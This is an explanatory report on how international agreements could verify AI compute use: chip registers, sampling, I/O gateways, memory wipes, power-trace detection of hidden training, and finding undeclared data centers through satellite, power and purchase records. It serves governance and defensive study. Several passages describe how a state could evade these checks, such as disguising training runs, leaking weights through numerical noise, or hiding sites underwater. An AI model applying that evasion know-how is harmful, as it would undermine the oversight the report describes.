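Every later count depends on the stock a state first declares. If a state leaves 50,000 chips out of that declaration, inspectors can count the rest perfectly for years and never find an error. The IAEA distinguishes between a correct declaration, in which everything listed is where it should be, and a complete one, which leaves nothing out. It learned the difference from Iraq, whose secret program led to the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access.

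Sales records are the best check on whether a country has declared all its chips. Epoch AI traced the owners of about 78 percent of the world's frontier AI chips without inspectors or any power to demand documents. Governments with access to the manufacturers' books should be able to trace more. For each country, they could add up the chips made there or imported, subtract those exported or destroyed, and compare the result with the country's declaration.

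But a chip's owner can be known when its location isn't. The large data centers that Epoch AI has identified individually hold only about 15 percent of the total. Chips are also resold, and a smuggled chip may appear in the records of an honest company that sold it years ago.

If the opening inventory missed 1 percent of the world's chips, about 200,000 would be unregistered. If most of them were as fast as an H100, their combined computing speed would be about 40 times the stricter of the two proposed limits. In a plutonium plant the uncertainty comes back every year with the new material, whereas nearly all the uncertainty about chips is in the first declaration and should shrink as old chips wear out, provided that every new one is registered. This is a reason to start a register early, even before governments agree on what it is for, because each year of unregistered production adds to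 the stock that someone will later have to find.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors can check a sample of the registered chips rather than every one, using the formula for the plutonium cans with N as the number of registered chips and r as the number missing. For a data center with 100,000 chips, the table gives the sample size needed for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. The last column shows how long the missing chips would take to perform 10^24 operations, the strictest proposed limit on training, if they were H100s running at a third of their peak speed.

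| Chips missing | Chips to check | Time for the missing chips to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 60 | 3.5 days |
| 1,000 | 300 | 17 days |
| 100 | 3,000 | 6 months |
| 10 | 26,000 | Almost 5 years |

A small team can check a sample of 300 chips in a morning, whereas 26,000 chips is more than a quarter of the site. Detecting a small theft requires the larger sample, but a small theft also takes much longer to become dangerous, so inspectors can spread the checks over a longer time. Checking 300 chips every 17 days comes to about 6,300 a year, and checking 26,000 over almost five years comes to about 5,500. In every row, roughly 17 random checks a day would probably find a gap before the missing chips could finish the prohibited training run.

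This is the chip equivalent of the IAEA's conversion times, and it can be used to decide how much inspection an agreement needs. The required effort depends mostly on the compute threshold. If the threshold fell to 10^23 FLOP, missing chips would reach it ten times sooner, and inspectors would need about 170 checks a day. At 10^22, they would have to check the equivalent of the whole site about every two months, and it would make more sense to seal the racks and watch the doors.

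The calculation also understates the inspectors' task in some ways. They might find the gap only on the last day of the training run, and to find it by the halfway point they would have to work twice as fast. A state could also take ten chips from each of a hundred data centers and combine them. Inspectors can address this by sampling from the whole national register. If a country has a million registered chips and 1,000 are missing, about 3,000 checks across all its sites give the same 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip, however the losses are spread.

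The state also must not know in advance which chips the inspectors will sample. If it knows which racks they will open, it can fill those racks with chips borrowed from another site. The IAEA deals with borrowed nuclear material by inspecting several plants at the same time. Data center inspectors could do the same, or wait until they arrive to choose the chips.

But inspectors learn less from counting chips than from counting uranium. If they returned to Iran and found all 440.9 kg of its most enriched uranium, they would know that none of it had gone into a bomb. If they lost access to a data center for a month and then found all 100,000 chips in place, they would know that nobody had taken any, but not what the chips had been used for. At a third of peak speed, those chips could have passed 10^24 FLOP in a little over four hours.

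## Checking what declared chips are used for

Confirming that all the declared chips are in place doesn't show whether they were used to train a new model, answer users' questions or forecast the weather. The inspected state could prove what they did by handing over its model weights, training data and code, but it won't, because a rival could then copy the model, and the data may include commercial or military secrets. Inspectors therefore need a way to check how the chips were used without seeing the weights, data or code.

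Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) was an early proposal to verify compliance with rules on large training runs by monitoring the chips that carry them out. Baker, Kulp and colleagues later broke the task into parts in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Inspectors have to confirm that each declared job was what the state says it was and that it complied with the rules. They also have to confirm that the declared data centers ran no other jobs, since a state could accurately describe every job it declares but leave others out.

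### Recording and rerunning jobs

Much of a data center's work can be repeated. If a state says that a certain model gave a certain answer to a certain question, anyone with the model and the question can run the job again and compare the results, which researchers call recomputation.

Checking records of what a chip was used for only works if the state can't make up a harmless record afterward. To prevent this, inspectors can keep a hash of the original record, which is a short string calculated from the file. Changing even one character of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can work backward from the string to the file. The state can therefore keep its data private, and inspectors would still notice if it later swapped in a different record.

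Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published a design in June for a gateway that would do this for a whole data center. It works as follows:

1. Every cable between the data center and the outside world runs through the gateway, and guards and sensors make sure there is no other connection. The gateway sits just inside the point where the site decrypts incoming traffic.
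2. The gateway cleans each packet of data. Besides its contents, a packet carries technical fields that the sender can fill in freely, and a state could hide messages there. The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side controls the result.
3. The gateway holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could also carry a message.
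4. It calculates a hash for each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. The state stores the contents.
5. A splitter on the inspectors' cable gives the state a copy of everything they receive. The state recalculates the hashes and confirms that nothing else has left the site.
6. Later the inspectors choose some hashes at random. The state has to produce the matching data, and a secure facility reruns the jobs.

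The sampling works the same way as it does for missing chips. If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 records gives a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, regardless of how much traffic the site handles.

The splitter matters because neither side can trust the other's electronics. Cankaya's working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* cites researchers who hid a malicious change in a chip by altering only the impurities in its silicon, which even an electron microscope can hardly detect. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides would trust, and Cankaya says they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A fiber splitter can be just two strands of glass fused together, so both sides can examine it under a microscope.

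The gateway is meant to keep the results of a hidden job from leaving the data center, but it can't detect whether such a job is running. It works much better for a large file of model weights than for a short answer to a single important question. Cankaya and colleagues accept that very small leaks are probably impossible to stop, and would combine the gateway with other checks on what the chips are doing.

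A larger leak comes from the answers. AI chips don't always add numbers in the same order, so rounding differs and a rerun may not match exactly. If inspectors tolerate small differences, a state could hide data in them. The team estimates that a site with 200,000 chips working at full capacity could leak 40 million bits a second this way, enough to copy a one-terabyte model in under three days. Reducing the leak a hundredfold would stretch that to almost eight months. The problem looks solvable, because DeepSeek has released software that makes its model's calculations repeat exactly, reportedly with little loss of speed.

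The gateway also does not restrict hidden messages coming into the data center, and the team has not yet tested it on hardware. A software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, whereas one link at the edge of a data center typically carries 100 billion. Other engineers have already built equipment that cleans traffic at that speed, so speed is probably less of an obstacle than proving that the site has no other way to communicate.

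### Where rivals could rerun a secret job

Someone still has to rerun the job, which requires the actual data. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a neutral data center that both sides would build, maintain and guard. The inspected state would send its data there encrypted. Computers at the center would check the data against the earlier hashes and run the inspectors' tests, and only the verdict would leave the center.

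The inspectors may have secrets too. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain dangerous knowledge, and a state that knew the questions in advance could train its model to pass. In the neutral data center, neither side would see the other's material. Both would inspect the equipment and software before use, then watch the site continuously for changes, so neither would have to trust the other.

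The difficulty is inspecting the hardware. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check an advanced chip's whole structure without destroying it. The two sides could jointly make simple monitoring devices in older chip factories, but rerunning a frontier model requires advanced chips.

Cankaya avoids the need for shared chips by having each side bring its own computers. Both sets would stand in an isolated room at the inspected state's site, so that state's data would never leave the site, even encrypted. The two sets would receive the same data, rerun the same job and compare verdicts, and a verdict would leave the room only if both sets reached it. This looks easier to negotiate than a neutral data center, because each side has to trust only the machines it made. But the inspected state would have to let a rival's computers process its secrets, and would rely on the room's isolation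 to keep those secrets from leaking.

A check can fail in several ways. If the state can't produce data that match the hash, it fails the check outright. If the data match but the rerun gives a different answer, the state may have lied about the job, or a machine may have malfunctioned. If the two sides' computers give different results, nothing leaves the room and an investigation starts. The two sides would need to limit how many times this can happen, because a rigged machine could leak one bit of information each time.

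These ambiguous results are like missing plutonium that may only be a measurement error. An agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every mismatch as cheating, but if they accepted every excuse, states would have little reason to fear detection. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on how to investigate, but doesn't specify the procedure. Inspectors need to catch a state cheating secretly only once, as he points out, but that helps only if the evidence is convincing.

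### Emptying the memory

Recomputation can show that the declared jobs are genuine, but it doesn't rule out another model in the site's memory. Inspectors can rule that out by making the state fill the memory with useless data. They send a short starting number, from which the machines calculate a very long series of values and write it over everything else. The inspectors then request values from random locations and allow too little time to recalculate them. A machine can answer reliably only if it has stored the whole series, which leaves no room for a model.

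*Memory Wipes*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, reports laboratory tests of this method. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, the firm overwrote more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of working memory. It also scaled up measurements from a server with Nvidia's H200 chips to estimate how long wiping a tray of GB200s, a newer Nvidia system, would take. The estimate was 43 minutes without the disks and possibly more than 24 hours with them. A one-terabyte disk with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes a second averaged only about 160.

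The machines have to be wiped at the same time, or the state could move its data from one to another. If a wipe took a day, doing it once a month would use about 3 percent of the site's computing time. Some memory would be left unwiped, because each machine needs a basic operating system to perform the wipe. Amodo expects to keep this below one gigabyte, but network switches also have memory, and it has not yet worked out how to wipe them.

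### Reading the power supply

Training and inference draw power differently. Inference only runs calculations forward through the model. Training also runs them backward, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and then updates the weights. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so power use briefly drops. Inspectors could look for this pattern without seeing the model or the data.

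Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used software to distinguish training from other work based on nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip, from a laptop processor to data center chips. The software was 98.2 percent accurate and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the other work as training.

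They then spent five rounds disguising training and teaching the software to recognize the disguises. It detected every disguise it had been taught. When the people hiding the training could study an earlier version of the software, it detected 43 to 87 percent of new disguises. It did better on training spread over several chips, detecting at least 99.6 percent even when the disguise was new. This is encouraging because frontier training uses thousands of chips, but the largest test used only eight.

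The readings also come through software that the government controls. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold only if the chip protects the readings from tampering, signs them and runs approved monitoring software. Without these protections, the government could send inspectors false readings.

An outside sensor avoids this problem. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, September 2026) describes a probe clamped around the power cables of a single H200. The probe measured the current about ten million times a second for five seconds at a time. The 930 recordings covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. Software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

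They also recorded 680 attempts to make training look like inference, which slowed the training by 28 to 69 percent. When they left one type of disguise out of the data used to train the detection software, it still caught at least 99 percent of cases for three of the four types, but only 48 to 88 percent for the fourth. Adding a rule based on the drop in power during the weight update raised this to at least 98 percent. They set the rule so that it mislabeled none of the genuine inference or non-AI work used to calibrate it.

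In November, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a monitor that learns what the declared work looks like and flags anything else, rather than learning to recognize training. Inspectors then don't have to anticipate every disguise. He recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small model with 168 million weights. On the test day, the monitor caught all 188 scored short episodes of training hidden among the declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

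The monitor depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If inspectors leave out some permitted work, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, so they know something is wrong. But if prohibited work gets into the recording, the monitor may treat it as normal and raise no alarm. Kimpson found that inspectors can expose some of these failures, but not all, by running a known training job and checking that the alarm goes off. Inspectors would probably have to supervise the recording closely and repeat it whenever the state introduced a new kind of job. Kimpson didn't test the monitor against a state that adapts its disguise to it.

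False alarms that seem rare on one chip would be constant in a large data center. If 100,000 chips were answering users and Rahman and Tajdari's false-positive rate applied, about 3,000 chips would appear to be training at any moment. One false alarm every 8.8 hours on each chip would mean more than 11,000 an hour across the site, although that rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. Inspectors could choose to respond only when many chips triggered alarms at once, since a large training run would involve thousands. That would filter out random errors, but an unusual permitted job running on thousands of chips could still trigger alarms on all of them.

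The two experiments on supply current also left out an important kind of training. Post-training often consists mostly of inference, as the model attempts each problem many times, with only occasional updates to its weights. The experiments' accuracy may not hold for this kind of training.

Power readings reveal less than a copy of the model would, but Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and weights, and even users' text. Gargiulo and Kulp's own software worked almost as well with 256 times fewer measurements, so inspectors could use a slower probe, which would presumably reveal less.

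### Mechanisms inside the chip

The chip itself could provide the most precise evidence of how it is used, because it carries out every step of the computation. Some chips already have relevant security features. Secure boot checks that a machine starts with approved software. Confidential computing runs a job in an environment that protects data while the chip is using them, and it lets an outsider verify which software the chip is running. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), these protections began with ordinary processors, and Nvidia recently extended them to its AI chips as more work moved to those chips.

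This can serve as another source of hashes for the neutral data center, in place of a network gateway. It has also worked outside the laboratory. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected a piece of code together and ran it on private data from more than one organization, without any organization seeing another's data. Harack thinks companies and regulators could use the approach widely now.

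He is much less confident about using confidential computing between great powers. Companies designed it to protect commercial data, and he thinks it would be foolhardy to assume that it could withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. The team that studied Nvidia's version also found security issues, which it reported to the company. An inspected state also has an advantage over an ordinary hacker because it has the chip in its own building.

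Future chips could have stronger protections, but Harack and colleagues expect it would take several years to manufacture enough of them to matter. Nvidia and Huawei might have to cooperate, and the US and Chinese governments would each suspect that the other's chips contained a hidden function. Millions of older chips would still lack the protections.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a compromise in which a tamper-resistant device would sit beside the AI chip, intercept the data it exchanges with other chips, and check whether the data match the declared job. Baker and colleagues think engineers could fit some of these devices to existing chips, but that the strongest versions would need new hardware around the chip. They also worry about letting monitoring devices shut chips down, since whoever controlled the devices could cripple another country's data centers. They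 suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

### Inspectors, cameras and switching off

Every technical check relies on people to some extent. A network gateway is useless if someone runs a second cable out of the building, and a power probe must be on the right wire. Cankaya would have cameras or guards record who enters a data center and which machines they touch, and sensors listen for radio or sound signals from the servers. Inspectors would check the equipment at random. The inspected state could insist on teams from different backgrounds who watch one another, to make bribery and spying harder.

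*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes these inspections as deployable now, but notes that they take a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. It also describes a proposed scale for AI audits whose highest level combines surprise visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring designed to detect deception. The people who proposed the scale say this level is not yet feasible.

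Human inspectors also remember what they see, whereas both sides can examine a program line by line and make sure it keeps only the information it needs. Harack regards this as a major advantage of automated checks. A government worried about what inspectors might learn would probably prefer the program if it trusted the machine running it.

The simplest thing for inspectors to verify is that a chip is off. They could cut the power, seal the racks and install a meter without learning anything about the models. Kimpson's recordings suggest that even an idle chip is easy to recognize. When he trained a monitor only on inference, its alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the time that the chip was idle.

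Switching chips off also ends their legitimate use, so it suits a temporary pause or a site under suspicion better than permanent regulation. Turning off only some of a site's chips would still slow a prohibited training run, which would take about 100 times as long with 99 percent of them off.

### Combining six kinds of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification because no single method is reliable enough against a capable government. They want each layer to be able to verify compliance on its own, so that the system still works if one fails.

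| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features in AI chips | The chip's own record of its work | The two sides may not trust the chip |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Devices need vetting and protection |
| Power and other sensors | Total activity, compared with declared jobs | Estimates may be too imprecise |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | Staff may be loyal or afraid |
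| Interviews | Inconsistent accounts | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Hard for others to confirm |

Inspectors use the sensor layer to check for undeclared work as well as for signs of training. They rerun a sample of the declared jobs to check that the descriptions are accurate, then estimate the site's total computation from the power readings. If the declared jobs account for only part of that total, the site also ran jobs it didn't declare.

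The protection six layers provide depends on whether they fail separately. If each has a 50 percent chance of catching a violation and all are fully independent, the chance that at least one catches it is over 98 percent. But network taps and power sensors both depend on guards keeping the site secure, and a government that can intimidate its engineers weakens both whistleblowing and interviews. In the extreme case, the three technical layers fail together, as do the three that rely on people, and the chance falls to 75 percent. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", which is a more reasonable description of the technology than of the people and buildings around it.

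The six layers also apply only to large projects, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of AI chips running for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months at a third of their peak speed would perform about 7 × 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP). An agreement that prohibits training above 10^27 FLOP would allow a run of that size, but one with a limit of 10^24 would prohibit it.

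### How soon, and at what cost

Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify compliance with rules on data center computation, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They think engineers could design and install monitoring devices outside the chip in as little as several months. Their plans are meant to work even if developers can train models across many small data centers and armed forces use AI for secret work. But they expect verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even after those five years.

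Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that states could get around the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start sooner. A government that wanted an agreement next year would therefore have to rely mainly on whistleblowers, interviews and visits, and add the hardware layers later.

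Few useful cost figures exist. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months, plus cheap parts. For a complete system, Cankaya's target is below 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 percent, which he thinks political and commercial acceptance will require. At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100s cost roughly $3 billion, so a system monitoring that many would have to cost less than about $300 million, and ideally less than about $30 million. Harack and colleagues leave open what their network-based scheme would cost at full scale.

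### The first pilots

Two companies are trying to turn these ideas into working systems. One of them, Amodo, is building a recomputation pilot on a rack of H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The pilot combines network taps with DiFR, a method for checking a model's answers despite small numerical differences between runs. Amodo has not yet reported results.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project due to last 18 months inside a government-funded research institute. The startup is fitting monitoring equipment to two servers, each with eight H100s, while the servers continue their normal work. The equipment is supposed to verify where the chips are, what kind of job they are running and which model they have loaded. The institute will choose how to attack the system without showing Lucid its plan,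 and the results will be public even if they are embarrassing.

This kind of test is badly needed, because designers are poor judges of their own security. Lucid Computing cites a progress review by Amodo, which found that the methods for rerunning jobs had advanced well, but that the security of the machines that would do it, the installation of network taps and physical protection were all behind schedule. Hostile testing of recomputation had not begun. Lucid's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* says the company offers researchers free access to a site in Sunnyvale, California, but the site has only one cabinet so far and may not get any AI chips.

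One of Lucid's targets is to estimate computation from power use with an error of no more than 10 percent. That would be useful on 16 chips, but at a site with 100,000 H100s the same error could hide the work of 10,000, which could perform 10^24 operations in less than two days. Measurement error causes the same problem at large plutonium plants.

The test cluster is also just small enough to escape monitoring under MIRI's proposal, which covers only clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. Lucid says its system is not good enough for a treaty and that nobody has worked out how to extend it to 100,000 chips. The system cannot verify anything about chips the operator has not declared.

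## Finding undeclared facilities

Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons program through the 1980s while IAEA inspectors visited the country twice a year. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its declared material was where it should have been. The program was discovered only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, and this changed how the agency looks for facilities that a state has not reported.

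### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before the Gulf War, inspectors at the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre, near Baghdad, saw two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to Thorne (1992) in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010) report in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* that some of the secret work went on in the buildings next door.

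Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimate that the program employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, cost perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion, and was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. Iraq was enriching uranium with calutrons, machines built around huge magnets. The Manhattan Project had used them at Oak Ridge, but the United States later abandoned them for a more efficient process. When inspectors returned in 1991, they were looking for centrifuges. The 1946 advisers had worried about unknown processes, but an obsolete one hid Iraq's program nearly as well as an unknown one would have.

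Iraq had nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. Some came from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and some was a by-product of making phosphate fertilizer. Better checks at the declared buildings would not have helped, because Iraq wasn't taking material from them. The standard safeguards agreement confined routine inspections to certain points in declared facilities and gave the agency little information about anything else in the country. The agency could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it needed grounds for choosing a place and had only press rumors.

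The checks might have caught a different kind of cheating, the diversion of declared material. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq started a crash program to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel. The IAEA later judged that this would have been a "readily detectable" violation. But inspectors visited six months apart, so they might have detected it only after Iraq had made the uranium metal. Air raids stopped the work in January 1991.

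After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to look anywhere in Iraq. At Tarmiya, which Iraq said made transformers, they found a huge electricity supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets, which were inconsistent with that claim. Soon afterward, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. Veterans of the Manhattan Project's calutron work studied the inspectors' pictures of Tarmiya, and the discs turned out to be calutron magnets. Iraq kept one team out of a military camp for three days and moved the magnets. The team then arrived unannounced at another camp and photographed nearly a hundred trucks carrying the equipment out through a rear exit. In July Iraq admitted to the enrichment program.

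### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA and its members spent the next six years working out how to find such programs without a war. In May 1997 the agency's board approved a model for the Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement. The protocol gives inspectors several things they lacked in Iraq.

A state has to describe its whole nuclear industry, including its plans and its manufacture and export of sensitive equipment, not just its nuclear material. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site and can ask to visit other places to resolve a question or inconsistency. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* gives the notice period as 24 hours for a location the state has not declared, and as little as two hours for some visits to declared sites.

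Inspectors can also collect environmental samples outside declared sites. Work with uranium releases microscopic particles, which settle on walls and equipment and are very hard to clean off. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in the particles to determine whether anyone has enriched or irradiated the uranium. Analysts in Vienna compare the state's declaration with satellite images, scientific papers, trade data and information from other governments. A mismatch gives the agency a reason to ask for a visit.

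An IAEA article argues that if inspectors had had these powers, Iraq could not have hidden most of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. This is convincing for Tuwaitha, where inspectors would only have had to go to neighbouring buildings, but less so for Tarmiya, a separate site that the agency would first have needed a reason to visit.

Environmental sampling has produced the clearest results. In 2019 and 2020, when Iran was applying the Protocol voluntarily, inspectors visited three undeclared sites there, at Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad. They found man-made uranium particles at all three, as the IAEA's director general reminded the board in June 2025. The particles had survived for years after the work that produced them. Iran stopped applying the Protocol in February 2021.

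Iran could stop because no state has to accept the Protocol. By June 2025, 144 states had one in force, according to the IAEA. In a statement to the agency's board, the EU (2026) noted that inspectors had concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 states and were still evaluating another 63. The number of states with that conclusion had also been 75 a year earlier. Rosenthal and colleagues also list what negotiators gave up to reach agreement. States have to report their exports of specialized nuclear equipment but not their imports, although the agency had once proposed requiring both, and nobody checks the export reports systematically. The lists of equipment to be reported leave out dual-use equipment and anything used to build the weapon itself.

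The Protocol has not yet exposed a secret enrichment plant. An opposition group revealed Iran's plant at Natanz in 2002, and Western governments revealed the one at Fordow in 2009. Iran was not applying the Protocol either time, so these cases don't show that the Protocol fails. Nobody knows whether it would expose a well-hidden plant in a state that had accepted it, partly because a state planning such a plant has good reason to refuse it.

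Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, observe that detection has tended to improve in bursts after a crisis, as it did after Iraq. Negotiators of an AI agreement could avoid waiting for a crisis by including the right to visit undeclared sites from the start.

### What gives a data center away

To find an undeclared data center, inspectors have to look for the building, its heat and its electricity supply, much as inspectors did at Tarmiya. A data center releases nothing like uranium particles, so swiping a wall can't show them that someone once trained a model there.

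Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outside. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a guide from the Federation of American Scientists, explains what to look for in images with a resolution of 50 centimeters or better. Cooling towers appear as rectangular clusters of large round fans, and chillers as boxes. Backup generators are thin rectangles in regular rows along the main hall. A building of similar size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

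Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how these signs become harder to spot as a site gets smaller. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could fit into about 2,000 square meters, but it would need cooling equipment that normally serves much larger buildings. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above roughly 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a small building with a row of towers stands out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same cooling equipment as a hotel.

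| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Cooling visible from outside | What else looks like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Few buildings of that size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Box-shaped chillers on a roof or pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | A large share of commercial buildings |

Electricity use is another clue. Most commercial buildings use less power at night, while a data center's demand stays high and nearly flat. Very large sites also need substations and transmission lines, which are visible in public satellite images. Scher and colleagues add that governments can share electricity data more easily than most intelligence because it is less sensitive. But even a steady load of 10 MW does not identify an AI site. Between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide probably use more than that,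 and so do smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has 137 identified mining sites, some using as much as 500 MW. A data center using only 100 kW would be hard to distinguish from millions of ordinary customers. Electricity records also belong to utilities in the inspected state, and a government that wanted to hide a site could generate its own power there.

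Construction is easier to see than operation, because cleared land, new foundations and a growing substation show up in a series of images. FAS used such images to follow a data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, and xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, and found that the companies' announcements did not always match what was on the ground. This method works less well when the owner converts an existing building. xAI put the first Colossus in a disused appliance factory, though the power equipment it added outside was easy to see.

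Purchases leave records too. A data center needs chips, transformers, generators, chillers and switches, and Baker and colleagues suggest asking suppliers who their customers are. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s cost about $300 million, which few buyers can spend unnoticed. A hundred cost about $3 million, an ordinary purchase for a university or a medium-sized company. Smaller sites also employ fewer people and attract less press coverage.

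Together, these clues can reveal a lot about a site that someone has already found. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) uses satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and regulatory filings to estimate that one Nebraska site holds 199,000 H100-equivalents and supplies its computers with 237 MW. Estimates from cooling equipment can be wrong by a factor of two, according to TechSpot. They are accurate enough to show that a site is large, but not to check how many chips it declares.

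The Omaha figures also show that power is becoming a poorer guide to computing capacity. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW in 2028, so each unit of capacity would need little more than a third of the power it needs now. A site that used 10 MW for its chips could then hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents.

### How small a site can outsiders find?

In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that outsiders can mostly find sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which use roughly 10 MW, if nobody is trying to hide them. Below that size, detection quickly becomes much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone can rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government is trying to hide it, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

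The 10 MW figure rests partly on knowledge of cooling equipment and partly on one experiment. In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a program that recognizes data centers in satellite images. It recognized every one above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below it, which used 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. But four is a very small sample, and a program that could find half of all small data centers would still miss all four about one time in sixteen.

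Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis. They say it shows that detection is possible at 10 MW but does not establish the smallest detectable site, and that intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers. They also consider concealment poorly studied.

Recognizing a data center in a picture is easier than searching a country for one. If a program wrongly flagged only 1 percent of buildings, a search of a million large buildings would produce 10,000 false alarms, and someone would have to investigate each one. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI, which searches the United States using permits, news reports and images, expects to miss many sites below 100 MW. Most of those sites are not secret, and the United States publishes far more records than a government hiding data centers would.

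A state might try to hide a large data center on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) studies one with 100,000 H100-equivalents. It would need 150 to 200 MW, which an undersea cable could deliver, and the sea would cool it. Satellites probably wouldn't detect the warmer water in most open coastal areas, and underwater microphones would have to be within about 5 to 20 km to detect the site.

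Maintenance is the main obstacle to hiding a data center at sea. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips, the run was interrupted about every three hours, and repairs often mean unplugging a part by hand. Construction would also be hard to hide, because only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay suitable power cables, and others can track them. Teague and colleagues think a government would do better to use a mine or an ordinary industrial building, where technicians can walk in and equipment arrives in ordinary trucks.

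Seismic sensors might detect the fans and compressors of an underground site, but only from nearby. Like the particles found in Iran, they can confirm a suspicion once inspectors have a particular site to check.

### When a hidden site matters

Whether inspectors need to find a site of a given size depends on how quickly it could break the agreement. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. If 40 percent of that is useful, each chip contributes 4 × 10^14 operations a second, somewhat less than in the earlier estimates for faster 8-bit arithmetic. The time that n chips need to perform C operations is

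t = C / (n × 4 × 10^14) seconds

Together, 10,000 chips perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second. At that speed, they would take about a month to reach 10^25 FLOP and about eight years to reach 10^27.

An eight-year training run makes little sense, because a competitor who started later with better chips and methods would finish first. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses this reasoning to estimate the longest run worth attempting. The estimate is about four and a half months at today's pace of progress, and about two years if an agreement slowed progress as much as MIRI's proposal is likely to. The last column of the table shows how many chips could reach each limit in that time.

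| Training limit | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | Chips needed to reach it in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1 month | 3 days | 7 hours | 40 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 9.5 months | 1 month | 3 days | 400 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8 years | 9.5 months | 1 month | 4,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 9.5 months | 40,000 |

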